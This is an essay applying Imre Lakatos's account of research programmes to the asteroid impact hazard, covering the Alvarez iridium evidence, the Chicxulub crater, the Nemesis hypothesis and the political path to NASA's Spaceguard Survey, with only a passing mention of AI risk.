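# How the asteroid impact hazard became a measurable research programme, and whether AI risk can follow

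## What is a research programme, and what would an empirical belt be for a hazard warning?

The asteroid impact hazard is the danger that an asteroid or comet will hit the Earth and cause damage, ranging from broken windows in one city to failed harvests across the world. In 1980 a few astronomers argued that such an impact could wreck civilisation, but they had little beyond argument to support the claim. By 2026 astronomers had a catalogue of these objects, could forecast a single asteroid's path decades ahead, and had used a spacecraft to shift an asteroid's orbit. This change is relevant to people who warn of other catastrophes, including the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, because they also have to show which of their claims can be measured.

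The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) gave an account of how a body of scientific claims grows, and its terms can describe what changed as the asteroid impact hazard became measurable. He never applied the account to a warning, and it needs some adjusting to fit one.

### Near-Earth objects

Asteroids are bodies of rock or metal, most of which orbit the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. Comets contain a lot of ice and spend most of their time much farther out. Astronomers call either one a near-Earth object (NEO) if its orbit brings it closer to the Sun than 1.3 times the Earth–Sun distance. The definition depends on distance from the Sun, and many NEOs never come close to the Earth. Nearly all known NEOs are asteroids.

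An impact's effects depend mainly on its energy, which is half the object's mass times the square of its speed. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so an asteroid twice as wide carries eight times the energy at the same speed. Impact energy is usually measured in megatons. One megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons. The energies below are calculated with this formula for a stony sphere with a density of 2,600 kilograms per cubic metre, arriving at 20 kilometres per second, both typical values for an asteroid. A comet can arrive at more than twice that speed, which gives it more than four times the energy for the same mass.

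| Diameter | Energy (megatons) | Rough reach of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.5 | Injuries and broken glass across a city, as at Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 |
| 50 m | 8 | Flattened forest or buildings over tens of kilometres, as at Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 |
| 140 m | 180 | Devastation of a whole region |
| 1 km | 65,000 | Possibly worldwide |
| 10 km | 65,000,000 | Mass extinction |

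The fourth row includes "possibly" because the global-catastrophe threshold is uncertain. This is the asteroid size above which an impact would cause worldwide damage and threaten civilisation. Researchers usually place it at a kilometre or two, but nobody has observed an impact of that size on Earth.

### Hard core, protective belt and the discovery of Neptune

Lakatos worked in Karl Popper's department at the London School of Economics. Popper held that a theory is scientific if its supporters can specify in advance an observation that would refute it. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) objected that when a fact contradicts a good theory, scientists call the fact an anomaly and look for something else to blame. If they find nothing, they often keep the theory anyway.

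They have a logical excuse. Newton's laws alone are not enough to predict what the night sky will look like, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out; an astronomer also needs the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies involved. Call the laws C and the added assumptions A1, A2 and so on. Suppose C and the A's together imply that a planet will be at a certain spot tonight, and it isn't there. It follows only that C or at least one of the A's is false, and the astronomer has to choose which to reject.

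Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, described scientists as working within a research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core and differ in their auxiliary claims. The hard core consists of the central claims that the programme's adherents decide not to give up when a prediction fails. The auxiliary claims form a protective belt around it, and scientists test, revise and replace these instead. A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt. The plan comes mostly from the theory, and much less from the latest anomaly. For example, Newton started with one point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like Sun. He knew that this model was false, and he replaced it step by step with models in which the Sun moved too, the bodies had size and the planets pulled on one another.

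The discovery of Neptune illustrates these parts. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers could see that Uranus, then the outermost known planet, was straying from its calculated path. In *Imre Lakatos's methodology of scientific research programmes & the mantle plume hypothesis*, Rossetter identifies Newton's mechanics as the hard core and the claim that the Sun had seven planets as part of the belt. Astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up that claim. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and Johann Galle, in Berlin, found the planet within a degree of that position.

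Until Galle observed the eighth planet, a sceptic could fairly have called it an excuse. It was a respectable excuse because it predicted something that nobody had any other reason to expect, and because Galle might have found empty sky. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, turned this into a definition. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel, previously unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observers confirm some of those predictions. A programme that is both is progressive, and one that is not is degenerating. In practice, adherents of a degenerating programme tend to keep adding claims that only accommodate failures that have already happened.

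Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, and astronomers later tried the same manoeuvre that had worked for Uranus. They proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody found it. Rossetter dates the degeneration of Newton's programme from this failure, since later repairs, such as a Sun with unevenly distributed mass, had no predictive power. Nobody could have told from the form of the two proposals alone which planet was real, so we can judge a programme only once it has a record.

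Lakatos counted what he called postdiction as a kind of prediction, so a theory about a hazard can earn credit for an ancient event if its supporters work out what traces the event should have left and somebody then finds them. In the 1968 paper he asked for new empirical content at every step but for confirmation only "intermittently", so supporters can persist, within reason, when a revision isn't confirmed at once.

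### What is odd about a warning

Lakatos's favourite research programmes explain phenomena such as the motion of the planets and the bending of light near the Sun. In the radio talk he also treated Marxism as a research programme, and faulted it for failed forecasts about society and for explanations that its adherents supplied afterwards. Others have since applied his account to the study of the distant past. Rossetter applies it to mantle plumes, the columns of hot rock that some geologists think rise from deep inside the Earth. *Fossils with Feathers and Philosophy of Science* (Havstad and Smith, 2019) applies it to the dispute over whether birds descend from dinosaurs. These are good precedents for using Lakatos on geological evidence, but they concern theories that explain what researchers can already observe, whereas the impact hazard is a claim about what may happen and how probable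 it is.

The probability is hard to test by waiting for impacts. Suppose an asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth once in 500,000 years on average. The chance of a century without such an impact is then 99.98%. If the true rate were ten times lower, the chance would be 99.998%. A century without an impact therefore cannot distinguish the two rates, and 10,000 years without one would hardly do better (98% against 99.8%). A single impact would favour the higher rate but not establish it, because a rare event can happen early.

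Popper had already encountered the general form of this problem. Probability statements are irrefutable in form, as Lakatos notes in a footnote, but scientists can make them refutable by agreeing on how improbable a result must be before it counts against the hypothesis. This works well for dice, but it requires many events, and impacts that threaten civilisation are too rare.

A worse difficulty is that only the disaster itself would confirm the warning beyond dispute. Unlike an astronomer who predicts a planet, one who predicts a catastrophic impact hopes to be wrong or to be heeded. If a spacecraft deflects the asteroid in time, there will be no impact to provide the confirmation that a Lakatosian would ordinarily ask for.

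So the testing has to happen in the protective belt, and in only part of it. The warning needs some claim about whether a society could survive a year without harvests over most of the world, and nobody can measure that without the catastrophe or something close to it. But researchers can measure the age of a crater, the number of asteroids above a given size and the path of a particular asteroid, and can find that their earlier claims were wrong. The empirical belt is the part of the protective belt made up of such claims. The term is not Lakatos's. He described the whole belt as open to refutation, which is a fair assumption for claims about planets but less so for claims about the collapse of civilisation.

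A research programme can have an empirical belt without making progress. Lakatos remarks that someone who knows swan A is white achieves nothing by discovering that swan B is white; a new fact must be improbable, or even impossible, in light of what people knew before. Finding one more asteroid of a familiar kind therefore doesn't count as progress, though it may have great practical value. To make progress, researchers have to predict something that could prove wrong, such as an undiscovered crater of a certain age or a measurable change in an asteroid's orbit. This test is arguably too demanding for a field whose main job is to take a census of asteroids, but it guards against mistaking a long list of measurements for support of the warning.

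A programme can also progress in this sense while its warning becomes weaker. For example, a survey could confirm a novel prediction and in doing so show that the danger is smaller than its discoverers feared.

Lakatos's patience with young programmes suits a hazard warning less well. He said in the talk that "one must treat budding programmes leniently", since they may take decades to get off the ground. A physicist can wait that long, but a government deciding whether to pay for telescopes has to act while the programme is still young, and the disaster could happen before the evidence is in.

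### The core and its five auxiliary claims

The hard core of the impact hazard programme is that bodies still strike the Earth, that larger ones do so less often, and that a large enough one would cause a global catastrophe.

This is a reconstruction, as no group of astronomers met to declare those claims off limits. In *Imre Lakatos*, Allan (2016), who accepts most of the theory, lists objections that apply fully here. One is that even Newton's followers did not all treat his laws as untouchable by decree. Another is that one can identify a hard core only with hindsight, as Lakatos admitted, and that without clear rules a historian may pick whatever suits the story. Havstad and Smith add that a programme may begin from a commitment as vague as "birds are descended from dinosaurs", and that at the start it is often hard to tell which claims belong to the core. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia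 of Philosophy, a rational reconstruction in Lakatos's sense shows an episode as a series of reasonable responses to a problem and leaves the rest to a separate "external" history. In the asteroid case, that leaves out a lot, including politicians and budgets.

The core is also less remote from observation than Newton's laws were. If astronomers had searched thoroughly and found no large bodies on orbits that cross the Earth's, the core would have been hard to defend. It is still a core because its adherents could reasonably keep it after smaller setbacks. If a supposed impact crater turned out to be volcanic, they would strike it off the list and go on believing that bodies hit the Earth.

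Like Newton's laws, however, the core yields hardly any predictions alone. It contains no rate, no date and no figure for what counts as large enough. Five auxiliary claims connect it with things that people can check:

1. Past impacts left traces, which geologists can recognise and tell apart from the work of volcanoes.
2. Researchers can calculate the rate at which bodies of each size hit the Earth, although nobody has seen the large ones arrive.
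3. They can estimate the damage that an impact of a given energy would do.
4. Astronomers can forecast a single impact, or rule it out, by following one object along its orbit.
5. Engineers can deflect an object that is on course to hit.

This list readily suggests a positive heuristic, which is to look for impact craters, count the asteroids, find the largest first, calculate their orbits and learn to deflect one. Hindsight may make the heuristic seem more obvious than it was.

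The claims bear on the core in different ways. If geologists had found no traces of past impacts, or if the calculated rate had come out near zero, the core would have looked doubtful. If every attempt at deflection had failed, bodies would still strike the Earth, and there would be more reason to worry. But the case for paying for a search would have been weaker, because a forecast is worth much less to people who can do nothing about it except evacuate.

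## What did the Alvarez impact hypothesis predict, and what was found?

Before 1980, nobody had successfully used the first auxiliary claim, that past impacts left recognisable traces, to explain a catastrophe. Geologists knew of three craters at least 100 kilometres wide, but nobody had a measurement that tied an impact to a mass extinction. In 1956, the biologist Max de Laubenfels had argued that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs with a burst of heat. He based this on which kinds of animal survived and on the burnt forest at Tunguska.

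Other scientists seem to have ignored de Laubenfels. Perkins, who studies the history of the debate at the University of Utah, thinks the culture wasn't ready for his idea. By 1980 the Cold War had made sudden destruction from the sky easy to imagine, and some geologists were losing their preference for gradual causes. That may be part of the reason, though it is hard to test. De Laubenfels had also given geologists nothing to look for in the rocks, while the group that revived his idea had a number they could check.

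### The iridium at Gubbio

The Cretaceous period ended 66 million years ago, when about half of all genera died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. Limestone near Gubbio, in Italy, records the extinction. It formed on the sea floor from the shells of plankton, and the larger shells, visible with a hand lens, stop abruptly at a layer of clay a centimetre thick.

The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel began by asking how long the clay at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary had taken to form (*Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, 1980). They planned to estimate this from its iridium, a metal that is far rarer in the Earth's crust than in meteorites because most of the Earth's iridium sank into the core with the iron. Meteoritic dust settles at a fairly steady rate, so a thin layer of clay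 with a lot of iridium should have formed slowly.

The boundary clay contained far more iridium than expected, at 9.1 parts per billion compared with about 0.3 in the clay residue of the limestone below. None of the 27 other elements the team measured even doubled relative to the general trend. The team then found that iridium was enriched 160-fold at the boundary in Denmark and 20-fold in New Zealand. Two clay seams just below the boundary at Gubbio had no detectable iridium, so clay doesn't concentrate the metal by itself.

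The team first suspected a supernova, an exploding star, close to the Sun, which some palaeontologists already favoured. A chemist could test this idea because a supernova should make about one atom of plutonium-244 for every thousand atoms of iridium. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of 80.5 million years, so any that the Earth contained at its formation has decayed by a factor of about 10¹⁷, but more than half of what arrived with the iridium would remain. The team separated plutonium from the boundary clay, bombarded it with neutrons and looked for the characteristic gamma rays. They detected none, although they could have detected a tenth of the expected amount of plutonium-244.

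They did not regard this as conclusive, since seawater might have separated the plutonium from the iridium. So they also compared the two stable isotopes of iridium, whose ratio in the debris of a single supernova could differ from the solar system's by as much as a factor of two. The ratio in the boundary iridium matched that of ordinary iridium to within 1.5%. Malvin Ruderman, a leading proponent of the supernova theory, gave it up in a short letter, which Alvarez quoted in *Experimental Evidence That an Asteroid Impact Led to the Extinction* (1982).

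### From iridium to an asteroid 10 kilometres wide

If the iridium came from one body within the solar system, its quantity gives the body's mass. Let *s* be the iridium per unit area, *A* the Earth's surface area and *f* the fraction of iridium in carbonaceous chondrites, a primitive kind of meteorite. If all the debris spread evenly over the globe, the mass is

*M* = *sA* / *f*

At Gubbio, *s* was 8 × 10⁻⁹ grams per square centimetre. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, gives about 41,000 tonnes of iridium worldwide. Dividing that by *f*, 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, gives 8.2 × 10¹⁶ grams. The paper's figure is 7.4 × 10¹⁶ grams, presumably because the team used less rounded inputs.

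But only some of the debris would have reached the stratosphere and travelled. The team put this share at 0.22, the figure for the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883, because it was "the only relevant number available". Dividing 7.4 × 10¹⁶ by 0.22 gives 3.4 × 10¹⁷ grams. At a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that mass is 6.6 kilometres across. The rounding hardly matters, because the diameter grows only with the cube root of the mass, and the larger figure gives 6.9 kilometres. Denmark has roughly ten times as much iridium per unit area as Gubbio, so the same calculation gives 14 kilometres there.

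The team made three more estimates of the asteroid's diameter. They calculated 7.5 kilometres from the thickness of the clay, which they took to be fallen dust, and about 10 kilometres from the frequency of impacts. The third estimate, based on the darkness needed to stop photosynthesis, was consistent with these figures but too uncertain to add much. They settled on 10 ± 4 kilometres and described the four estimates as independent.

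The estimates from the iridium and from the clay were not independent, because both assumed that the same share of debris went up as at Krakatoa. If all the debris had gone up, both estimates would drop, to about 4.0 and 4.5 kilometres. The estimate from frequency came from matching the interval between large impacts with the interval between great extinctions, about 100 million years for each, so it presupposed that impacts caused the extinctions. The calculation did establish that an asteroid of a plausible size could supply the iridium.

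### Predictions and outcomes

In April 1982 Luis Alvarez gave the US National Academy of Sciences a numbered list of the theory's predictions and their outcomes. He was judging his own theory, and some of the items had been only implicit in the 1980 paper. The table combines the main items on his list with others from the paper and later results.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The boundary clay differs chemically from the clay above and below it | Held in Italy and Denmark (1980) |
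| The boundary has excess iridium worldwide | Denmark and New Zealand by 1980; 36 sites by April 1982 |
| The excess also occurs in rocks that formed on land | New Mexico (1981), then Montana |
| Land and sea extinctions coincided | Pollen evidence from New Mexico (1981); long dispute over dinosaurs |
| Impacts caused all five great extinctions | Failed at the first test, the Permian–Triassic boundary (by 1982) |
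| Somewhere there is, or was, a crater about 200 km wide | Chicxulub, about 180 km (1991) |

The riskiest test was whether rocks formed on land also had excess iridium. Critics suspected that a change in ocean chemistry had made dissolved iridium settle on the sea floor, in which case land rocks would have no excess. A referee objected on these grounds when the team applied for money to look in Montana. Carl Orth's group at Los Alamos then drilled into land deposits in New Mexico and found that iridium jumped by a factor of 300 where palaeontologists had placed the boundary. At the same level, the pollen of flowering plants fell by a similar factor relative to fern spores. In Lakatos's terms, the iridium excess on land was a novel prediction, and a good one because the rival explanation implied there would be none.

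The claim about all five extinctions did badly. The team found no iridium at the Permian–Triassic boundary, which marks an even larger extinction. Alvarez suggested, only as a working hypothesis, that a comet might have done similar damage while delivering a hundredth of the iridium. The 1980 paper had already included this possibility on the advice of the geologist Eugene Shoemaker. It could save the claim only by giving up the iridium evidence that made the claim testable. Alvarez still counted the prediction as partially confirmed, because he had an iridium layer from about 35 million years ago, near a lesser extinction.

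The team also had to change its account of how the debris spread. In 1980 they had assumed that dust stayed aloft for years. Brian Toon of NASA calculated that it would stay up for only three to six months, too short a time for winds to carry it between hemispheres, yet the iridium was found in both. Simulations at Los Alamos and the California Institute of Technology then showed that the fireball could throw material around the globe within hours. This change explained a fact that was already known, which earns a theory little credit on Lakatos's account. But the modellers also calculated that terrestrial rock would dilute the asteroid's material by 20 to 100 times, which agreed with the team's measurements.

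Some of the best evidence had not been predicted in 1980. Jan Smit found tiny spherules of the mineral sanidine at the boundary in Spain and Tunisia. A volcano could have made spherules, but the rare elements in the layer matched those of chondrites. From 1984 onwards, geologists also found shocked quartz at the boundary, with grains crossed by microscopic planes that form under extreme pressure. The philosopher Keith Parsons (2025), in *Inference to the Only Explanation*, points out that explosive volcanoes can also shock quartz, but that several intersecting sets of planes indicate an impact or a nuclear explosion. Both findings count as novel here because nobody had used them to build the hypothesis.

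### The crater

The team wanted to find a crater, but their hypothesis did not depend on it. They estimated a chance of about two thirds that the asteroid had fallen in the ocean, and much of the sea floor of that age has since sunk into the Earth's mantle, so failing to find a crater would have been only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

Antonio Camargo Zanoguera and Glen Penfield had already discovered the crater in the 1970s while surveying for oil in Yucatán, Mexico, according to Garrison-Morton, a bibliography of the history of medicine and science. In 1981 they proposed that an impact had made the large circular structure beneath Yucatán, but the people looking for the crater mostly missed their proposal. Debris around the Gulf of Mexico later narrowed the search, though one group was still searching the Caribbean sea floor in 1991. Carlos Byars, a reporter from the *Houston Chronicle*,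 eventually brought the 1981 proposal to the searchers' attention.

In *Chicxulub crater*, Hildebrand, Penfield and colleagues (1991) described a buried structure 180 kilometres wide that shows up in magnetic and gravity measurements and in oil wells. Its broken rocks contain signs of shock, and its once-molten rocks are similar in chemistry and isotopes to the glass beads found in debris at the boundary. They still called it a "possible" boundary crater in the paper's full title.

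To check whether the crater and the boundary were the same age, Carl Swisher and colleagues dated melted rock from Chicxulub and glass from the boundary in 1992. Both came out at 65.0 million years. Geologists have since recalibrated their dating methods, and Crater Explorer's *Chicxulub Impact Structure* gives the boundary's age as 66.043 million years, with an uncertainty of 11,000 years. In 2016 a drilling expedition took cores from the ring of hills inside the buried crater, and in 2021 researchers reported excess iridium in the sediment that had settled on top.

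Charles Officer was among the few geologists who remained unconvinced. In a 1996 book with Jake Page, he argued that volcanoes could supply both the iridium and the shocked quartz, and that Chicxulub was itself volcanic. He pointed to the variety of rocks there, because he thought a large impact would leave a single uniform sheet of melt. As Parsons recounts, impact specialists had long known that large impacts melt and mix many kinds of rock, so the variety was not evidence against an impact. The impact is now about as well established as anything in the geology of that period.

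### Did the impact cause the extinction?

An asteroid could have struck at the right time without being the main cause of the extinctions. The plankton extinction closely matched the impact in time, because plankton shells lie fractions of a millimetre apart and continue right up to the clay. The match was harder to show for dinosaurs. William Clemens, a palaeontologist at Berkeley, observed that the highest dinosaur bone at a site in Hell Creek, Montana, a *Tyrannosaurus* femur, lay 3.4 metres below the iridium. Sediment there built up at about a metre every 9,000 years, so the dinosaurs seemed to have died out some 30,000 years before the impact.

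Alvarez replied that the last fossil found does not come from the last animal alive. If fossils occur at random with an average vertical spacing *L* until a sudden extinction, the chance of a barren gap of at least *G* below the extinction level is e^(−*G*/*L*). The fossils in Clemens's own table were about a metre apart, so the chance of a gap of at least 3.4 metres is 3%. With a spacing of two metres, it is 18%. Alvarez added that if dinosaurs had already been in decline, as Clemens believed, their last fossils would be farther apart, and the gap would be even weaker evidence that they had died out before that level.

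The logic is sound, but 3% is uncomfortably low. Alvarez compared it with the 0.015% chance that dinosaurs, after 200 million years on Earth, would happen to die out within 30,000 years of an arbitrary date. This comparison unfairly favours his hypothesis because it treats extinction from other causes as equally likely at any time, while his opponents thought conditions were unusually bad for dinosaurs at the end of the Cretaceous.

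Philip Signor and Jere Lipps published a general version of the sampling argument in 1982, showing that rare species will seem to vanish before common ones even if all of them die on the same day. Further digging produced better evidence. In 2011 Tyler Lyson and colleagues reported finding a dinosaur's horn in Montana no more than 13 centimetres below the boundary.

The main alternative explanation for the extinction is volcanism. The Deccan Traps, in India, are enormous lava flows that erupted over several hundred thousand years around the boundary. Such eruptions release carbon dioxide, which warms the climate, and sulphur dioxide, which forms droplets that cool it. Officer proposed the retreat of shallow seas as a further cause, since it would have destroyed habitats. Others, such as the palaeontologist Anthony Hallam, accepted that the impact happened but saw it as the final blow to life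 already under stress.

Those who blame volcanism have a good general argument. Hallam surveyed fourteen extinction episodes and associated only the end-Cretaceous one with an impact. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* attributes most mass extinctions of the past 540 million years to huge volcanic eruptions. If volcanoes have usually caused mass extinctions, it is reasonable to suspect them in this one, when eruptions on such a scale were under way.

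The timing of the Deccan eruptions supports the impact hypothesis. *Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases* (Westerhold, Dallanave and colleagues, 2025) links the eruptions to changes in climate and dates the first of their two major chemical signals to 66.49 million years ago, more than 400,000 years before the boundary. *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event* identifies a volcanic cold spell about 30,000 years before the extinction. In the models it describes, such cooling lasts only as long as the eruption. The volcanoes may well have weakened some ecosystems, but these dates make them an unlikely cause of the sudden collapse at the clay layer. Two groups that dated the lavas in 2019 disagreed about how much erupted before the impact, so the volcanic contribution remains hard to quantify.

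Specialists still describe the dispute differently. *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event* calls the impact and the Deccan eruptions "fiercely contested" triggers, while *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns* finds the evidence "overwhelming" that the impact triggered the extinction in the sea. The second paper adds that it is still unclear how the environmental changes killed some groups and spared others. Nearly all the plankton with chalky shells died, for example, while diatoms, which have glassy shells, survived fairly well. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, 2025) gives the sulphur released by the impact a smaller role than earlier work did. There is therefore a strong case that the impact was the trigger, but less agreement about how it killed, and it is still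 unresolved how much harm the volcanoes had already done.

### Nemesis

The most ambitious extension of the hypothesis failed. In 1984 the palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that extinctions over the past 250 million years had peaked about every 26 million years. No known process on Earth repeated at that interval. Two groups of astronomers independently proposed that the Sun has a faint companion star, soon known as Nemesis. It would disturb the distant cloud of comets around the solar system once per orbit and send some of them towards the Earth.

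By Lakatos's standards this was a respectable proposal, because telescopes could find such a star. Infrared surveys of the whole sky have not found it. In 2014 Kevin Luhman used images from NASA's WISE satellite to rule out anything larger than Jupiter within 26,000 times the Earth–Sun distance. A star would have been visible much farther out, anywhere on its supposed orbit.

Whether extinctions follow a regular cycle is still disputed. In 2010, Adrian Melott and Richard Bambach found a similar cycle in a longer fossil record, but judged it too regular for Nemesis to have caused, because passing stars would have altered its orbit. The Nemesis hypothesis was abandoned, as Vulcan had been. The impact hypothesis survived because it had never required a second star or impacts at regular intervals.

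### How philosophers have read the case

In papers from 2001 onwards, the philosopher Carol Cleland used the Alvarez hypothesis to explain how scientists can know about the distant past without experiments. She argues that they develop several rival hypotheses and then look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains far better than the others. Past events leave many traces, and a few are often enough to identify the event. The iridium and the shocked quartz were enough to identify the impact, and researchers identified the crater after many specialists had already made up their minds.

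Patrick Forber and Eric Griffith objected in 2011 that a single trace is rarely such strong evidence, because interpreting it requires background assumptions that may be wrong. In their view, the case rests on lines of evidence that depend on different assumptions. A mistake about the chemistry of iridium would not explain the intersecting planes in quartz or the circular magnetic anomaly under Yucatán. This standard explains why the evidence for the impact became so strong. The four estimates of the asteroid's size fell short of it because they shared more assumptions than the team acknowledged.

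Parsons describes the debate as inference to the best explanation, in which scientists accept the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. He thinks these inferences are strongest when the data allow only a few candidates and one of them explains varied evidence in detail, by a cause known to exist and to be powerful enough to produce it. At the extreme, the data leave only one explanation. He rightly points out that researchers had to argue from the crater's detailed features that an impact, not a volcano, had made it, though others call the crater the smoking gun.

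His account works better for the impact than for the extinction. He reasons that a mass extinction occurred, that a huge impact coincided with it, and that such an impact would have been enough to cause it. All three claims can be true even if the Deccan eruptions also contributed to the extinction. Geologists can rule out the eruptions as the source of the shocked quartz, but that doesn't show that they played no part in the extinction.

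Cleland and Parsons both give prediction less importance than Lakatos does. The search for iridium on land showed that prediction mattered more in this case than either of them allows.

### One example, but no rate

The boundary layer shows that an asteroid impact can cause global damage, even if volcanoes had already weakened life on Earth. One impact spread debris over the whole planet, and most of the ocean's chalky plankton disappeared from the rock record at that layer. But the asteroid was about 10 kilometres wide and had roughly a thousand times the energy of a one-kilometre object, the size at which the threshold for global catastrophe may lie. Its effects are therefore of little help in estimating where that threshold is.

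One event also can't provide a useful estimate of how often such impacts happen. If this was the only impact of its size in the past 540 million years, the 95% confidence interval for the average time between such impacts runs from about 100 million to 20 billion years. Studying other extinctions would not narrow that range much, because most of them seem to have had different causes. Researchers had to count craters and asteroids to estimate the rate.

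## How did the warning become a search ordered by Congress?

Astronomers had begun to estimate the rate of impacts long before the Alvarez team found iridium at Gubbio. In 1941 Fletcher Watson, of Harvard, based an estimate on the first three asteroids known to approach the Earth: Apollo, Adonis and Hermes. The sample was tiny, and astronomers had by then lost track of all three. In 1949 the astrophysicist Ralph Baldwin reasoned from the Moon's craters that the Earth must have suffered a similar bombardment, since the Moon has always accompanied it. He saw no assurance that the impacts "have all been restricted to the past". NASA's *Introduction* to a 1992 report on the hazard cites both men to show that scientists had roughly understood the danger for half a century. In the 1950s Ernst Öpik, an Estonian astronomer working in Northern Ireland, wrote that enormous impacts must occasionally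 happen and suggested that they might explain mass extinctions.

Few scientists followed up on these warnings. Many geologists attributed Meteor Crater in Arizona and similar structures to volcanoes until Eugene Shoemaker and others showed in the 1960s that impacts had made them.

Students were the first to work out a response in detail. In 1967 Paul Sandorff, who taught engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told his class to suppose that the asteroid Icarus would hit the mid-Atlantic at noon on 19 June 1968, with an energy of 500,000 megatons. Icarus was actually due to pass at a safe distance that month. According to National Geographic, the students had 70 weeks and could use only existing technology. They proposed launching nuclear warheads on Saturn V rockets, which NASA was building for the Moon landings.

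Clark Chapman writes in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that the students worked in a political and cultural vacuum and that their study led nowhere. Chapman is a planetary scientist who took part in most of the events that followed, so his history is unusually well informed, but he also wanted the search to happen.

### The Snowmass workshop

By the end of the 1970s, astronomers had much more evidence. Apollo astronauts had brought back rocks used to date parts of the Moon's surface, and spacecraft had photographed craters on Mercury and Mars. According to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history, the agency had funded the first major search for near-Earth asteroids in 1973, at Palomar Observatory in California. Tom Gehrels, an astronomer at the University of Arizona, was promoting a telescope called Spacewatch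 that would search for these asteroids electronically.

In June 1980 NASA's outside advisers met on Martha's Vineyard to suggest new directions for the agency. One group proposed that NASA investigate the danger from asteroids and comets. In response, NASA held a workshop, which Shoemaker chaired, in Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981.

Chapman, who was at Snowmass, knows of no evidence that the Alvarez hypothesis, published that same June, prompted all this. The Alvarez team had presented its iridium results at conferences in 1979, so one of the advisers might have heard of them, but the astronomers already had their own reasons for concern. The 1992 report, by a committee on which Chapman served, dates significant scientific attention to the hazard from the Alvarez paper. Both accounts can be right if asteroid specialists recognised the hazard on their own and the link to the dinosaurs' extinction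 drew wider attention to their work.

At Snowmass, Chapman worked in a small group that tried to express the danger in terms comparable with other natural hazards. It concluded that there was a small but real risk of an impact that would threaten civilisation. Such an impact could be far weaker than the one that ended the Cretaceous, though far stronger than Tunguska. Chapman writes that neither this conclusion nor the fuller analysis he published with David Morrison of NASA in 1994 differed fundamentally from what Watson, Baldwin and Öpik had seen. He had reason to present his own paper as a breakthrough, so his judgement is credible. In Lakatos's terms, the hard core had barely changed in fifty years, while the protective belt had gained more known craters and asteroids, and better instruments.

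The participants drafted a 90-page report, but NASA never issued it. Chapman later interviewed Shoemaker, other members and the NASA official responsible, and found that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report. Some people had suspected that the agency disliked the discussion of nuclear explosives as a defence. One contributor, George Wetherill of the Carnegie Institution, had feared that advocating nuclear weapons in space would destabilise the Cold War. Shoemaker published his estimates of impact frequency in 1983, but the workshop's main conclusions reached the public only in 1989, in the last chapter of *Cosmic Catastrophes*, a popular book by Chapman and Morrison.

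### Scientists who did not want the subject

In 1988 Chapman and Morrison submitted an abstract on the present-day impact hazard to a conference at Snowbird, Utah, on impacts and mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared that talk of a modern catastrophe would distort a rational discussion of the Cretaceous boundary. The fear had some basis, because that dispute was already heated. After an appeal, the organisers let the two men present a poster but not give a talk.

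Their risk analysis was also slow to reach print. They first planned it for *Scientific American*, then decided that the subject needed a peer-reviewed journal and sent it to *Science*. The editors rejected it without review, "for reasons that were never satisfactorily explained to us", Chapman writes. *Nature* published it early in 1994. Leading journals reject many papers without review, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of hostility. But no technical article on the hazard appeared in a peer-reviewed journal until 1992, eleven years after Snowmass.

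People who worked on the hazard also complained of a "giggle factor". A warning that the sky might fall sounded like a children's story or a bad film, and politicians who repeated it risked ridicule. When Vice-President Dan Quayle expressed concern in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists made fun of him, and he is said to have been angry with the adviser who had arranged it. *Look Out*, an article in Time magazine, quoted a congressional aide as saying there was "a high giggle factor" when members first heard the proposals.

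### A near miss and two workshops

In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide, later named Asclepius, passed the Earth at nearly twice the distance of the Moon. Astronomers discovered it only after it had gone by. NASA announced that it would have hit the Earth if it had arrived six hours earlier, and the story made headlines around the world. The announcement was wrong, because the asteroid's orbit does not quite cross the Earth's. Many asteroids pass closer without anyone noticing.

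The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the professional society of aerospace engineers, responded with a paper that recommended studying how to find more such asteroids and how to stop them. It took the paper to Congress. Morrison had meanwhile briefed about 25 congressional staff members, including Terry Dawson, who worked for the House science committee. George Brown, a Californian congressman with a degree in physics, asked Dawson to draft language for NASA's authorisation bill, which the committee adopted in September 1990. The committee said the detection rate "must be increased substantially" and directed NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting or destroying them.

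Morrison chaired the workshop on detection. Its 24 members came from four continents and met three times in 1991. They named their proposal the Spaceguard Survey, after a programme in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973).

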